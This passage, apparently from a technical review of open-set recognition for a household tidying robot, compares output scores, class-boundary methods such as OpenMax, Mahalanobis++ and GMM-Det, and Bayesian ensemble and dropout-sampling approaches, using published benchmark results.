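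In the OpenOOD benchmark, Zhang and colleagues test ImageNet classifiers on two groups of unknown pictures. The near group contains SSB-hard, which covers 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO. The far group contains iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. They sorted these sets by their difficulty for detectors, so "near" partly means "hard" here.

Their 2023 results with a ResNet-50 are old now, but they show the pattern behind the first view. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.760 on near unknowns and 0.852 on far ones. Maximum logit had 0.765 and 0.896, and energy had 0.759 and 0.895. The best of the more elaborate methods that left training unchanged was ASH, which alters the network's features before computing an energy score. It had 0.782 and 0.957. The added complexity was clearly worthwhile on far unknowns, but on near ones ASH gained only 0.022 over plain confidence. In a smaller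 test with 200 known classes, confidence with temperature scaling was the only method applied to the ordinarily trained network that beat plain confidence on near unknowns.

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 pictures from each of the common test sets and found that many supposedly unknown pictures contained a known object, including 41.6% of those from SSB-hard. When a recognizer correctly names such an object, the test counts the answer as an error.

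They therefore built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", and checked each of its 5,879 pictures by eye. More than half of its 64 classes are species of animals, plants or fungi. Only four classes come from a collection of indoor objects, so the dataset is of limited use for judging performance in kitchens. Across the classifiers they tested, only a few methods beat confidence with any consistency, and those used features as well as logits. With one vision transformer, maximum logit and energy clearly beat confidence on average, but the gain for maximum logit came mainly from the easier classes.

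Liang and colleagues published newer figures for the individual scores in 2025, again for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95, where lower is better, and its last column averages the results on iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

| Score | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Far sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 73.6% | 54.1% | 39.2% |
| Maximum logit | 76.2% | 59.5% | 38.2% |
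| Energy score | 76.5% | 60.6% | 38.4% |
| LogitGap | 75.5% | 53.6% | 36.3% |

Energy, which can separate the two cushion lists, did worse than confidence on both near sets. Evidently the overall level of the logits did not reliably distinguish unknown objects for this network. LogitGap did better than confidence on far unknowns but not consistently on near ones, and its average AUROC over all five sets was only 0.0003 higher. It helped more with CLIP, an open-vocabulary model. On the largest version that Liang and colleagues tested, FPR95 on NINCO was 64.4% with LogitGap, compared with 69.5% with confidence.

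The newest and hardest test comes from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who looked for mistakes in ImageNet's own collection of known pictures and found 655 that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One is a black-footed cat labeled "lynx", and another is a concert tuba labeled "French horn". Over half show a close relative of the class they were filed under. All of them come from the same source as the known pictures, so differences in photographic style give a detector little help. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on eight networks. The table gives FPR95 for six of the scores on the oldest network design, on the most accurate network, and on average over all eight.

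| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 85.8% | 70.5% | 78.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.0% | 67.8% | 73.9% |
| Energy score | 88.9% | 67.2% | 73.3% |
| GEN | 86.3% | 67.0% | 74.9% |
| ASH | 86.4% | 87.2% | 92.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 80.2% | 65.0% | 70.3% |

GEN is a variant of entropy that uses only the most probable classes. Relative Mahalanobis++ measures how far an object's features are from those typical of the known classes, and it was among the best scores on most of the networks.

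On this test the energy score came within about three percentage points of it. ASH, the leading method of 2023, did far worse than any of the simple scores on the newer networks. This is probably the best evidence for the first view, since a household robot's recognizer may well use a design on which nobody has tried the elaborate methods. Energy did better than confidence on seven of the eight networks and worse on the ResNet-50, which was again the exception.

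However, "competitive" is a modest claim here, because even the best combination of network and score accepted 64.4% of the unknown pictures. Energy also compares less favourably by AUROC, averaging 0.733 against 0.796 for relative Mahalanobis++.

Results are much better for less similar unknown objects. With EVA02-L, the best of the 21 scores accepted 16.9% of NINCO, 5.8% of OpenImage-O and 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants. With a ResNet-50, the best scores accepted 59.4%, 44.9% and 31.4%, so changing the network made a larger difference than changing the score usually does. The winning scores for EVA02-L on these three sets all used features, but Rozumnyi and colleagues report only the winners, so the simple scores may have done noticeably worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the known objects from samples of eleven older test sets. On these samples, a score computed from logits alone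 came first three times, including energy on SSB-hard, with an FPR95 of 24.0%. Each sample had at most a few hundred pictures, too few to settle a close ranking.

Simple scores can also be better at rejecting blank images, an advantage that averages over photographs don't show. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested plain black, white and grey images, such as a robot might get from a broken or covered camera. With one modern convolutional network, confidence rejected all of them, while two feature-based methods accepted every one as a known object. With the same network, however, confidence accepted 60.5% of images with another synthetic pattern.

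### Known objects that are hard to name

The main objection to this view is that a low score has more than one cause. A half-hidden bag and an unfamiliar object, such as a potato ricer, both give the network fewer familiar features to respond to. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) describes simple scores as strong baselines when accuracy on the known classes is high, but identifies partly hidden objects as a weakness. Li and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that uncertainty about a label is the wrong quantity to measure.

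Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by adding harder pictures of known classes, which an ideal detector would still accept. These included pictures with blur, noise and other corruptions, pictures in unusual styles such as drawings, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. The AUROC of confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near unknowns and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far ones. Most other methods also lost more than 0.10 on near unknowns. The loss may be smaller in a living room, where drawings of objects are rare, but blur and poor light are common there.

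Defenders of confidence scores can answer that many of these rejections were correct. On the harder mixture, the classifier named only 54% of the known pictures correctly, down from 76%. AUROC counts rejecting a blurred cushion as a mistake even if the robot was about to call it a bag. But a robot should not act on a wrong name, whether the object is unknown or merely hard to see, and in both cases it can leave the object alone or ask someone. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using confidence to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution examples.

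This answer is reasonable for confidence but not for energy. The network has an even chance of misnaming an object with logits of 6, 6 and 1, and its confidence drops to 49.8%. But the object's energy score is 6.70, higher than the clear cushion's. An engineer who switches from confidence to energy to catch more unknown objects may lose some protection against ordinary mistakes.

The answer also doesn't cover known objects that the recognizer names correctly but with a low score, such as the half-hidden bag and the cushion on its edge in the ten-object example. Rejecting these objects leaves the room untidy for no benefit. Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not set a blurry dog aside as something new.

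A robot would benefit from knowing why a score is low. If a bag is half hidden, the robot can move and look again, but moving won't help if the recognizer has no name for the object, such as a potato ricer. A single number doesn't distinguish these cases. The cat on the sofa is harder still, because its score isn't low. If a real cushion produces the same logits as the cat, none of the five scores can distinguish them.

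## Second view: every known class needs a boundary

Scores computed from the logits don't measure how similar an object is to the training examples, so a robot that relies on them can fail to recognize as unfamiliar an object that has a high cushion logit but is unlike every cushion in the training photographs. Walter Scheirer, Terrance Boult and the researchers who built on their work consider this the basic defect of closed-set recognizers. They propose drawing a boundary around the examples of each known class. The robot then calls an object a cushion only if it falls inside the cushion boundary, and treats any object outside every boundary as unknown, even if the classifier's confidence is high.

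### Open-space risk

An image's features can be treated as coordinates, making each image a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Suppose there are only two features, and the training images of bags lie around (0, 0) and those of cushions around (4, 0). A classifier might put the border halfway, at 2 on the first axis. It would then label every point to the right of the border a cushion, including one at (400, 300), far from any training example.

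Scheirer and colleagues made this argument about support vector machines, which look for the border with the widest gap between two classes. In their illustration, a machine that separates dogs from birds and frogs would probably label a raccoon "dog", because nothing limits how far the dog side extends. They call the region far from known examples "open space", and define open-space risk as

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

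Here f(x) is 1 where the recognizer accepts x as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere. S is a large ball that contains both the class's training examples and the open space O. The risk is the fraction of the region accepted as "cushion" that lies far from any known cushion.

For a straight boundary, this fraction is close to one. Suppose the training examples fit into a ball of radius 1, S has radius 10, and the boundary runs through the centre of both. With two features, open space makes up 1 − (1/10)², or 99%, of the cushion region. With a thousand features, it makes up practically 100%. A boundary that closely surrounds the known cushions reduces the fraction to zero.

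A recognizer could also avoid open space by accepting almost nothing, so Scheirer and colleagues minimize the sum of open-space risk and a weighted measure of error on the training data. Their method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second border parallel to the first, which turns the dog region into a slab. By their simplest measure, the slab's risk falls to zero as the outer ball grows, even though the slab extends without limit, so they also penalize its thickness.

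Later methods close the region on all sides. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) proves that the open-space risk is zero with a suitable threshold on a score that falls with distance from the training data. The same holds for sums of such scores with non-negative weights.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the formula measures volume and does not count objects. It treats all parts of open space alike because nobody knows where unknown objects will turn up. If cats fall inside the cushion boundary, a recognizer with zero open-space risk can classify them all as cushions. The definition also does not specify how to measure distance, or in which space.

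### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult chose the space of logits for their method, OpenMax, which replaces the softmax step of a trained network. To prepare it, engineers run the training photographs through the network, keep the ones it labels correctly, and average the logits for each class. They then measure how far each photograph lies from its class mean and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances in each class (Bendale and Boult used the largest 20). The fit gives each class a function F, which rises from 0 for a typical distance to 1 for a distance beyond the outlying examples.

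For a new object, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and lowers the logits of the top α classes. The class at rank i keeps the fraction

w_i = 1 − ((α − i) / α) · F_i(d_i)

of its logit, where d_i is the object's distance from the mean of that class. The amounts removed add up to a logit for a new class, "unknown", and softmax then runs over all the classes including this one. The robot rejects the object if "unknown" wins, or if the winner's probability is below a threshold. (The formula printed in the paper has 1 − F in place of F, which would penalize the most typical cushions. The accompanying text makes clear that F is meant.)

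Say an object has logits of 6 for cushion, 2 for bag and 1 for shoe, and α is 3. If typical cushions have logits around (12, −3, −4), the object is far from the cushion mean. Assuming F is 1 for all three classes, the logits shrink to 2, 1.33 and 1. The 4.67 removed from them becomes the logit for "unknown", which has a probability of 88%. If typical cushions instead have logits around (6, 2, 1), F is 0 for cushion. The logit for "unknown" is then only the 0.67 removed from bag, and the probability of cushion is 98%.

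Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network, with 50,000 pictures of known classes, 15,000 of unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns designed to get high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax confidence did with its best threshold. It did particularly well on the fooling images, which raise one logit without producing the pattern across related classes that a real photograph does.

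OpenMax's success with fooling images matters less in a home, where a robot rarely meets them. Bendale and Boult concede that OpenMax can miss an unknown object closely related to a known class, such as another species of shark, and they keep the confidence threshold partly for this reason. OpenMax also cannot separate a cat from a cushion if the two produce identical logits, since both are then at the same distance from every class mean.

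### Distance from a class mean

The last layer of a network condenses perhaps a thousand features into a much smaller set of logits, so two objects with equal logits may still have different features. A distance measured between features can use that difference. The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2018, starts from the average features μ_c of each class. It also uses a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary around these averages and how they vary together. All classes share the same Σ. The squared distance of an object with features h from class c is

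D² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The robot finds the class with the smallest distance and rejects the object if even that distance is above a threshold.

With two uncorrelated features, the formula divides each squared difference by that feature's variance and adds the results. Suppose "cushion" has mean (4, 0) and variances 1 and 0.25. If the features follow a bell curve, 95% of real cushions have a squared distance below 5.99. An object at (5, 2) has a squared distance of 1²/1 + 2²/0.25 = 17, so the robot rejects it. With only the straight border at 2 on the first axis, the robot would have labeled it a cushion. An object at (6.2, 0) is about as far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its squared distance by the formula is only 4.84 because cushions vary more in that direction, so the robot accepts it.

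A sleeping cat might have features (4.2, 0.1). Its squared distance from the cushion mean is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, so the robot accepts it as a cushion. Tightening the threshold doesn't help, because about 96% of real cushions are farther from the mean than this cat, and any boundary that excluded the cat would exclude them too. The boundary fails because the two features describe what cats and cushions have in common.

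A third feature that responds to ears could solve the problem. If it has mean 0 and variance 0.01 for cushions and a value of 0.9 for the cat, it adds 81 to the cat's squared distance, which puts it far above the limit of 7.81 for three features. But training on cushions, bags and shoes does not push a network to develop such a feature. This is also why a distance score did so poorly on dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment.

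The feature may not help much even when a network has it, because distances add up over all the features. With 1,024 independent features that follow a bell curve, the squared distance of real cushions averages 1,024, and the 95% limit is about 1,100. A cat that resembles a typical cushion in every feature except the one for ears would average 1,023 + 81 = 1,104, so nearly half of such cats would fall within the limit.

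Real features don't follow the bell curve closely either. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why the score works well on some networks and badly on others that are just as accurate. They found that the length of the feature vector varies much more than the method assumes, both within and between classes. On a SwinV2 transformer, images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were known or not, so the detector accepted many unknown ones. This also explains why some feature-based scores accepted the plain black and grey images of Bitterwolf and colleagues, since images with so little variation often produce short feature vectors.

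Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that this adds no settings to tune. The first column of the table gives the average FPR95 of 44 ImageNet networks over five sets of unknown pictures. The other columns give the SwinV2 network's FPR95 on two sets of near unknowns.

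| Score | 44 networks | SwinV2, NINCO | SwinV2, SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52.7% | 48.2% | 63.8% |
| Energy score | 53.0% | 38.3% | 47.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 58.2% | 81.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 31.3% | 62.0% |

The average is strong evidence for distance scores because it covers many network designs, and Mahalanobis++ was the best method on 30 of the 44 networks. Its lowest FPR95 on NINCO was 18.4%, with a large ConvNeXtV2 network, compared with 38.7% for confidence on the same network. Müller and Hein also highlight three networks on which the failures on blank and other synthetic images disappeared.

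The last column is less encouraging, because the energy score, which needs no boundary, beat Mahalanobis++ by 14 points. On two other networks that Müller and Hein describe in detail, the two scores were within three points of each other on SSB-hard. The figures are hard to interpret because many pictures in that set contain known objects, but they aren't evidence that a boundary solves the problem of near unknowns.

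Normalization also fits poorly with the theory of open-space risk. Normalized scores are the same for all points on a straight line outward from the origin, so the accepted region in the original feature space is an endless cone, most of which is open space. Bendale and Boult had warned that distances based only on angles may fail to limit open space for this reason. Yet normalization improved the results on almost every network. The region is bounded if it is measured after normalization, but then the guarantee depends on a convenient choice of space. Distance scores probably succeed on photographs because they accurately describe how known objects vary, with little help from the formal bound.

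### Distance from the nearest examples

A single mean may describe a class badly. For example, shoes seen from above and from the side could form two clusters, with the mean in the empty space between them. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid assumptions about the shape of a class by storing the normalized features of the training pictures. They reject a new picture if its k-th nearest neighbour among these features is too far away. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first makes the decision less dependent on a single odd training picture.

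On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with ImageNet as the known data, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 54.7% across four test sets, against 58.4% for energy and 87.4% for the Mahalanobis score without normalization. It beat energy only on textures, where it accepted 10.9% of the pictures and energy accepted 53.7%. Energy was better on the other three sets, one of plants and two of scenes, by 13 points on one of the scene sets.

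Later tests did not reproduce the large lead that Sun and colleagues reported over the Mahalanobis score. They had normalized the features for their own method, which lowered its FPR95 by 61 points in one experiment, but not for the Mahalanobis score on the ordinary network. When Müller and Hein normalized the features for both methods, the Mahalanobis score did better on all 44 of their networks, with an average FPR95 of 34.9% against 48.9%. Assumptions about the shape of a class seem to do less harm than Sun and colleagues supposed, at least once the feature vectors have equal length.

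Nearest neighbours have another use in robotics. Meyer and Drummond (2019), in *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision*, trained a network so that distance between features reflects similarity in kind. During training, examples of the same class pull together and examples of different classes push apart. The probability of a class depends on how near its examples are:

p(class | x) = Σ_(neighbours in class) exp(−d²/2σ²) / Σ_(all neighbours) exp(−d²/2σ²)

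Here d is the distance from x to a stored example, and σ sets how quickly an example's influence fades. Like softmax, this formula only compares classes with each other. Suppose σ is 1 and an object's only neighbours are a cushion at distance 10 and a bag at distance 11. Both are far away, but the formula gives "cushion" a probability above 99.99%. Meyer and Drummond therefore add a separate rule that rejects an object if its nearest example is beyond a set distance.

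They tested the method on collections of car models, flowers and birds, with half the classes known and half unknown. The unknown classes are near unknowns, since an unknown car model still looks like a car. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | Cars | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network, confidence | 0.833 | 0.851 | 0.731 |
| Metric learning, class probability | 0.890 | 0.904 | 0.784 |
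| Metric learning, nearest distance | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.796 |

The middle row uses the comparative formula without a distance limit and already achieves more than four fifths of the gain in each column. The trained features matter more here than the boundary. They probably worked well because telling 98 known car models apart requires details that also distinguish the unknown ones. Telling three coarse household classes apart would require much less detail. OpenMax did worse than the nearest-distance rule on cars and flowers and about equally well on birds. On flowers it was no better than plain confidence.

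A robot with such features can also ask useful questions. Meyer and Drummond's system chooses pictures that lie far from all labelled examples but close to many unlabelled ones, and asks the user to name them. In a home, this would favour a potato ricer that appears in forty frames over something glimpsed once in a blur. When the user labelled less than 10% of the new car pictures, accuracy averaged 16.3% higher than with the next best selection method. The experiments simulated the user and did not involve household objects, but few methods that only reject unfamiliar objects can choose questions in a similar way.

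### GMM-Det

A robot's object detector has to evaluate many boxes per frame quickly. Dimity Miller and three colleagues designed GMM-Det for this setting and describe it in *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*. Like OpenMax, GMM-Det works on logits, but it also changes how the detector learns to produce them.

In training, each class gets a fixed target point. Its coordinate is α for the class itself and −α for every other class. With three classes and α = 5, the target for cushion is (5, −5, −5). An extra term, the Anchor loss, penalizes the distance between an object's logits l and the target c_y of its true class y:

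loss = usual classification loss + λ · ‖l − c_y‖

A cushion with logits of 6, 2 and 1 has a usual softmax loss of only 0.02, so ordinary training would hardly change these logits. Their distance from the target is 9.3. With λ at the recommended starting value of 0.1, the extra term is 0.93, and training continues to push the bag and shoe logits down. The Anchor loss also fixes the overall level of the logits, which does not affect softmax.

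After training, the engineers collect the logits of correctly detected training objects and fit a Gaussian mixture model to each class. Each model is a sum of bell-shaped clouds with their own centres, spreads and weights, so a class can have separate clouds for different views. The engineers choose the number of clouds by testing how well the model separates correct detections from misclassified known objects, which stand in for unknown ones. In use, the robot computes how likely a box's logits are under each class's mixture and rejects the box if the likelihood is below the threshold for every class.

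Miller and colleagues tested GMM-Det on two standard photo collections, VOC and COCO, after removing every picture with an unknown object from the training data. They also used iCubWorld, which a humanoid robot recorded while a person held up objects. The known classes there were cups, books, potted plants and bottles, and the unknown objects were wallets, pencil cases, hair clips and sprayers. The table shows the share of correct detections that each method keeps when the threshold lets through 5% of open-set errors.

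| Detector and score | VOC | COCO | iCubWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, entropy | 48.7% | 59.6% | 33.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, GMM-Det | 70.2% | 69.5% | 54.7% |
| RetinaNet, confidence | 31.8% | 51.2% | 31.1% |
| RetinaNet, GMM-Det | 53.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |

The gains are large on two quite different detectors. Compared with the better of the two simple scores, AUROC on iCubWorld rose from 0.800 to 0.896 with Faster R-CNN and from 0.766 to 0.922 with RetinaNet. The computation added 3.5 and 6.7 milliseconds per frame, so both detectors still ran at about 20 frames per second or more. Accuracy on known objects changed little. It fell one point on VOC with Faster R-CNN and rose two with RetinaNet.

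The iCubWorld column is the most relevant to a tidying robot. Even there, a robot that tolerates only 5% of open-set errors has to discard more than 40% of its correct detections. The pictures are also simpler than a living room scene, because the test covered only the object in the person's hand.

The flexible shape of the boundary seems to account for much of the gain. Performance dropped significantly with a single round cloud per class. Without the Anchor loss, some combinations did slightly better than the full method, but they needed 11 to 14 clouds per class instead of five or six. The Anchor loss mainly makes the logits easier to model.

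*Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (Pershouse, Miller and colleagues, 2023) later applied the same idea with much less effect. Its detector, OW-RCNN, stores a mixture and a likelihood threshold for each class. Adding the mixtures reduced open-set errors from 7,061 to 6,957 in the first stage of the test, and by 10% to 15% in the next two. One reason may be that OW-RCNN checks a label against the mixture only if its score is below 0.5, so that an inaccurate mixture cannot cause a confident label to be rejected. A cat labelled "cushion" with a confidence of 0.92 would therefore not be checked.

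Pershouse and colleagues also tried an ordinary Faster R-CNN that labels every detection with a confidence below 0.2 as unknown. It made 3,925 open-set errors in the first stage, far fewer than OW-RCNN, but found less than half as many unknown objects. Supporters of plain output scores could fairly cite this result.

### Memory, speed and rare classes

The robot must store data about each class to set its boundary, and the amount varies greatly. With 80 classes and 1,024 features, the class means and one shared covariance matrix take about 4.5 megabytes at four bytes per number. A separate matrix for each class would take over 300 megabytes. GMM-Det needs less because it models the logits, which are far fewer than the features. Five clouds for each of 50 classes take less than 3 megabytes, even with full covariance matrices.

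Storing every example takes more memory. ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures, with 2,048 features each, take up more than 10 gigabytes. But storage is a weak objection to this view, because Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the pictures worked almost as well. With a ResNet-50 trained to group pictures by class, FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, and the search no longer added measurable time to the 7 milliseconds per picture.

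Rare known classes are a more serious difficulty. Suppose the owner teaches the robot "potato ricer" with 20 photographs. These cannot determine a covariance matrix for 1,024 features, because 20 points vary in at most 19 independent directions. Sharing one matrix among all classes makes the calculation possible, but only by assuming that ricers vary in the same way as cushions. OpenMax fits its tail to the 20 largest distances, so it would have to treat every ricer photograph as an extreme case. A mixture of five full clouds over 50 logits has more than 6,600 adjustable numbers per class, so it would need far more examples.

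The nearest-neighbour score can wrongly reject objects from classes with few stored examples. Sun and colleagues set k to 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1,000 pictures per class. If the robot has only 20 pictures of ricers, a real ricer's 1,000th-nearest neighbour always belongs to another class, and the robot may reject the ricer as too far from the stored examples. Taking a random sample and reducing k in proportion doesn't help, because the number of ricer pictures shrinks too. The engineers would have to use a small k or store the same number of examples for each class.

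Having few examples also makes thresholds less reliable. OW-RCNN sets each class's limit at the lowest likelihood among its own training examples. If a new ricer is just as typical as the 20 known ones, it has a 1 in 21 chance of being the least typical of all, in which case the robot rejects it. The real risk is higher, because the mixture was fitted to those 20. With 300 examples, the number OW-RCNN keeps per class in its later stages, the same calculation gives 1 in 301. But a single badly framed photograph among them can then set the limit so low that the robot accepts many unknown objects as members of the class.

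A single threshold for all classes can spread errors unevenly among them. Müller and Hein counted how many classes lost pictures when the SwinV2 network rejected 5% of the pictures from known classes. The rejected pictures came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes with the Mahalanobis score and from 728 with normalization. Random rejections would have affected roughly 900. A robot could therefore accept 95% of known objects overall and still reject almost every object of one kind.

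### Leaving room between the classes

If the known classes form tight, well-separated groups, more unknown objects should fall into the gaps between them. Contrastive training tries to form such groups by pulling the features of pictures from the same class together and pushing those of other pictures away. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, contrastive training lowered the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score on ImageNet from 54.7% to 38.5%. CIDER, a 2023 method from Ming and colleagues, adds a term that spreads the class centres apart on a sphere. Openset RCNN, a detector, applies contrastive training to individual boxes.

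Müller and Hein's 2025 results include an ordinary ResNet-50 and a contrastively trained one. Mahalanobis++ had an FPR95 of 52.0% on the ordinary network and 44.5% on the contrastive one. The nearest-neighbour score improved much more, from 67.8% to 47.0%, and so did energy, from 95.9% to 47.3%. Better-separated features evidently also help scores that don't use a boundary. But the two networks probably differed in more than the contrastive loss, so the comparison is only a rough guide to its effect.

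Müller and Hein chose to adjust the features after training because the strongest networks are pretrained on very large collections, and most users cannot repeat that pretraining. With this adjustment, the best of their 44 networks, a large EVA02 transformer, reached an average FPR95 of 17.7%. Part of that success may come from the pretraining data, which include ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more categories. The supposedly unknown classes of SSB-hard come from ImageNet-21k, so the network may have learned to distinguish some of them by name.

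An object that is new in every respect lacks that advantage. Contrastive training separates cushions from bags, but it moves only the classes it trains on, so nothing ensures that a cat will fall in the gap between them. The training may even make a cat harder to distinguish from a cushion, because it rewards the network for ignoring whatever varies from one cushion to the next. Cushions come in cotton, velvet and fake fur, so a network trained to ignore the covering may also ignore the cat's coat.

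## Third view: the network should measure its own uncertainty

Output scores and boundaries both rely on a single trained network. But training could have produced many other networks that label the training photographs equally well, because the photographs don't determine all of a network's millions of weights. One network might recognize cushions by their texture, another by their outline and a third by their lack of handles. All three give the same labels to cushions, bags and shoes, but they may give different labels to a potato ricer, which has the outline of one class and the texture of another. Supporters of the third view treat this disagreement as the sign of an unknown object.

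The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. Instead of choosing one set of weights W, a Bayesian gives every possible set a probability p(W | D), which is high for weights that explain the training data D well and were plausible beforehand. The prediction for an image x is an average over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW ≈ (1/T) Σ_t p(y | x, W_t)

Nobody can compute this integral for a modern network, so practical methods average over a small number T of sampled networks.

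### Ambiguous images and missing knowledge

A recognizer can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous, for example when a bag is blurred or half hidden. The research literature calls this aleatoric uncertainty, or data uncertainty. It can also be uncertain because its training data didn't settle the question, which is epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software library and benchmark, separate the two with a standard formula:

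H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p̄)

Here p_m is the prediction of network m, p̄ is the average prediction of all M networks, and H is entropy. KL measures how far one prediction is from another and is zero if they are identical. The first term on the right is the data uncertainty, and the second is the model uncertainty, measured as the disagreement between the networks. The table applies the formula to invented predictions from four networks.

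| Object | Predictions | Total | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred cushion | all four: 50% cushion, 50% bag | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Potato ricer | two: 99% shoe, 1% bag; two: 99% bag, 1% shoe | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Sleeping cat | all four: 97.6% cushion | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0 |

The entropy of the average prediction is the same for the blurred cushion and the ricer, but the disagreement between the predictions differs. A robot could use that disagreement to decide whether to look again or ask for a name.

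The cat gets a low value on both measures because all four networks make the same mistake. The formula doesn't compare the cat with the training photographs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on engineering simulation, makes this point about ensembles and adds that when networks are similar, the measured uncertainty is low even if their shared answer is wrong.

### Ensembles and dropout sampling

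An ensemble is the most direct way to get several networks. Engineers train the same design perhaps five or ten times, with different random starting weights and the training data in a different order. The robot runs every network on the image, averages their softmax outputs, and rejects the object if the entropy of the average, or the disagreement among the networks, is above a threshold. Five networks take roughly five times as long to train and run as one, and use five times as much storage.

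Dropout sampling needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero, and engineers normally switch it off after training. In 2015 Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. Each pass then zeroes a different random set of values, so it acts like a slightly different network, and the robot averages the passes as it would average an ensemble. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights approximates Bayesian inference, but the approximation is rough. Engineers usually choose the dropout rate in advance, so the variation between passes depends partly on that choice.

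### Matching the boxes

Averaging is simple for a classifier, which gives one prediction per picture, but a detector produces a new set of boxes in each pass, and the robot must work out which boxes belong to the same object. In one picture from the first study of dropout sampling for object detection, by Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, a single pass produced 9 boxes and 42 passes produced 393.

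They put boxes in the same group if their overlap was at least 0.95, where overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For two boxes 100 pixels square, this allows a sideways shift of 2 pixels (0.96) but not 3 (0.94). A minimum overlap of 0.8 often merged boxes from different objects in cluttered scenes. The 0.95 minimum leaves several groups on one object, but a later processing step can merge groups more easily than it can separate them. The 393 boxes formed 29 groups. For each group, the method averages the box coordinates and the softmax scores, and rejects the group if the entropy of the averaged scores is too high.

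Miller, Dayoub and colleagues compared many grouping rules in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (2018), using 20 passes per picture. They measured error as the average of the share of correct detections rejected and the share of wrong ones accepted, at the best threshold. The best rule, which required an overlap of 0.95 and the same top label, lowered the standard detector's error from 16.2% to 9.9% when the unknown objects were in underwater scenes, and from 23.5% to 17.8% when they were in ordinary photographs. The remaining error was much higher for the photographs, which are closer to what a household robot sees.

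Requiring the same label can hide the disagreement that should expose an unfamiliar object. If a ricer is a "shoe" in ten passes and a "bag" in the other ten, the rule puts the boxes in two groups, and each group can have a confident average. This rule still worked best, so part of the benefit of sampling probably comes from steadier scores and not from disagreement about labels. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule but multiplies a group's highest confidence by the share of samples that contributed a box. With five samples, two "shoe" boxes with a top confidence of 0.9 would get a score of 0.36.

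*Beyond Proposals* (2026) reports that slightly shifting the box around an object can abruptly change a detector's classification from known to unknown. Some of the variation between passes may therefore come from differences in box position.

### Rendered rooms and a campus robot

The main experiment by Miller, Nicholson and colleagues, which they presented in 2018, used 30,000 images from SceneNet RGB-D, 30 from each of 1,000 computer-rendered indoor scenes. The detector, a network called SSD, had no names for 100 of the 182 types of object in them. They compared the standard detector with a version that applied an entropy threshold after a single pass, and with dropout sampling. To summarize performance they used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R, the share of known objects found:

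F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Detector | Best F1 | Recall | Precision | Open-set errors at best F1 | Open-set errors at F1 of 0.220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.220 | 0.165 | 0.328 | 18,331 | 18,331 |
| One pass, entropy threshold | 0.227 | 0.160 | 0.392 | 12,638 | not reported |
| 10 passes | 0.270 | 0.214 | 0.364 | 20,991 | 8,225 |
| 20 passes | 0.292 | 0.244 | 0.364 | 24,922 | 8,313 |
| 30 passes | 0.301 | 0.261 | 0.355 | 28,431 | 9,003 |
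| 42 passes | 0.309 | 0.278 | 0.347 | 32,034 | 9,256 |

Ten passes reduced open-set errors from 18,331 to 8,225 at the standard detector's F1 score, but 42 passes produced 32,034 at the threshold that gave their best F1 score. The 42-pass figure is higher mainly because of that threshold. With a strict entropy threshold, the 42-pass detector matched the standard detector's F1 score and made 9,256 open-set errors. A looser threshold let it accept many more boxes on both known and unknown objects. This raised recall enough to bring F1 to 0.309, but more than tripled open-set errors. F1 counts those errors only through precision, so the threshold with the best F1 can be a poor choice for a robot that must not misclassify unfamiliar objects.

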